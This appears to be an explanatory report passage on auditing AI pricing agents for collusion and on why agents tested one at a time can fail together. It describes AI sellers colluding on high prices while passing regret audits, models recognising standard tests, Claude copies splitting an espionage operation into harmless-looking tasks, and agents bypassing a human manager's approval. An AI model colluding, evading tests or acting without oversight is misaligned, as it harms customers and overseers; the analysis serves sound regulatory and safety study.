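Colluding sellers could pass a weaker test. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that eliminates only external regret, the extra profit it could have earned by always charging the best single price. Its rival can get it to charge high prices for a fixed share of all periods. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both pass a test of external regret.

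The 2024 version required the seller to try every price now and then. A shop may have good reasons not to do this, for example if it always prices an item at 2.99 and never at 3.00. The 2025 version drops the requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried. It is still hard to apply to language models that name one price at a time and then hold it, because a seller that has always charged the competitive price may be unable to show that other prices would have earned less.

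Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. The auditor usually knows only a range for a seller's cost, and the seller passes if its regret is low for any cost in that range. In the two-firm market, 1.925 is the monopoly price when a unit costs 1 and the competitive price when a unit costs about 1.53. If the auditor accepts costs up to 1.53, two sellers charging the monopoly price can look competitive. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers, whose regret was high when the auditor used a narrow range around the true cost but low when the range extended far above it.

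An audit can also fail sellers that do customers no harm. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, which was close to cost. Their regret was large because they could have earned over three times as much at a higher price.

### Should the law require such audits?

In the United States, sellers who collude on prices generally break the law only if they communicate. The emails in Vending-Bench Arena could therefore matter in court, while two agents that settle on high prices without communicating might be acting legally. Donald Turner, who once headed the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts have no good remedy for such pricing, because they can't order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. A regret audit partly answers his objection. Under the audit, a seller is expected to respond to its rivals' prices in its own immediate interest, and an auditor can measure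 whether it does.

Hartline and colleagues sort the proposals by two doctrines of American antitrust law. A per se rule forbids a practice outright, while the rule of reason weighs its purpose and effects in the particular market. San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting is a per se rule. It is easy to apply, but it excludes software that would lower rents. A regulator could instead require proof that a program meets a formal specification, run it through standard tests, or attach a second program that keeps its regret low. Requiring sellers to pass a data audit would also be a per se rule, but deciding which costs are believable would still take judgement about the individual market, under the rule of reason.

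Language models make some of these options harder. Their "source code" includes billions of numerical weights, which an inspector can't read as a pricing rule. Standard tests are easier to run, but a model may recognise them. Two ordinary prompts led GPT-4 to set quite different prices, so a test result may also stop applying when the owner edits the prompt. Auditing data from actual sales avoids both problems because the auditor examines what the deployed agent did, but it can detect harm only after customers have been harmed.

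### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

A group of agents can do things that none of its members would do alone. Anderson gives the example of hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025. One copy of Claude split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies carried them out. A test of how each copy responded to its own task would have found little wrong.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a related result about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by either alternative. They call an agent individually corrigible if this holds when every other agent is off, which is what a test of a single agent would measure.

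In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the company's profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 for both estimates. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

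| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. But in the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without asking. Agent 1 fears that the manager will run only campaign 2, which it expects to lose money, and launching campaign 1 rules that out. Agent 2 reasons the same way. By their own estimates, both would do much better if both waited.

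With this manager, an agent waits only if its expected gain or loss from acting is at most half the variance of its estimate. When agent 1 is alone, its expected gain or loss is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so it waits. When campaign 2 is running, launching campaign 1 changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' earnings. Agent 1 expects that change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.16 and it launches.

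If the profits of the two campaigns were just added together, individually corrigible agents would also be corrigible together. Agrawal and colleagues show that even a small fixed bonus for running both campaigns can stop this from being true. Their example depends on an agent that is only just willing to wait when alone, but they report the same failure for several other ways of combining the profits. The agents also choose simultaneously and can't talk to each other, though talking might help them agree to wait.

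The simplest protection in the example is to remove the option of launching without the manager's approval. Where operators can't block an action, they have to test the agents together, with the same incentives and beliefs about one another that the agents will have in deployment. Developers rarely publish such tests. In the system cards that accompany new models, Anderson could find only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.
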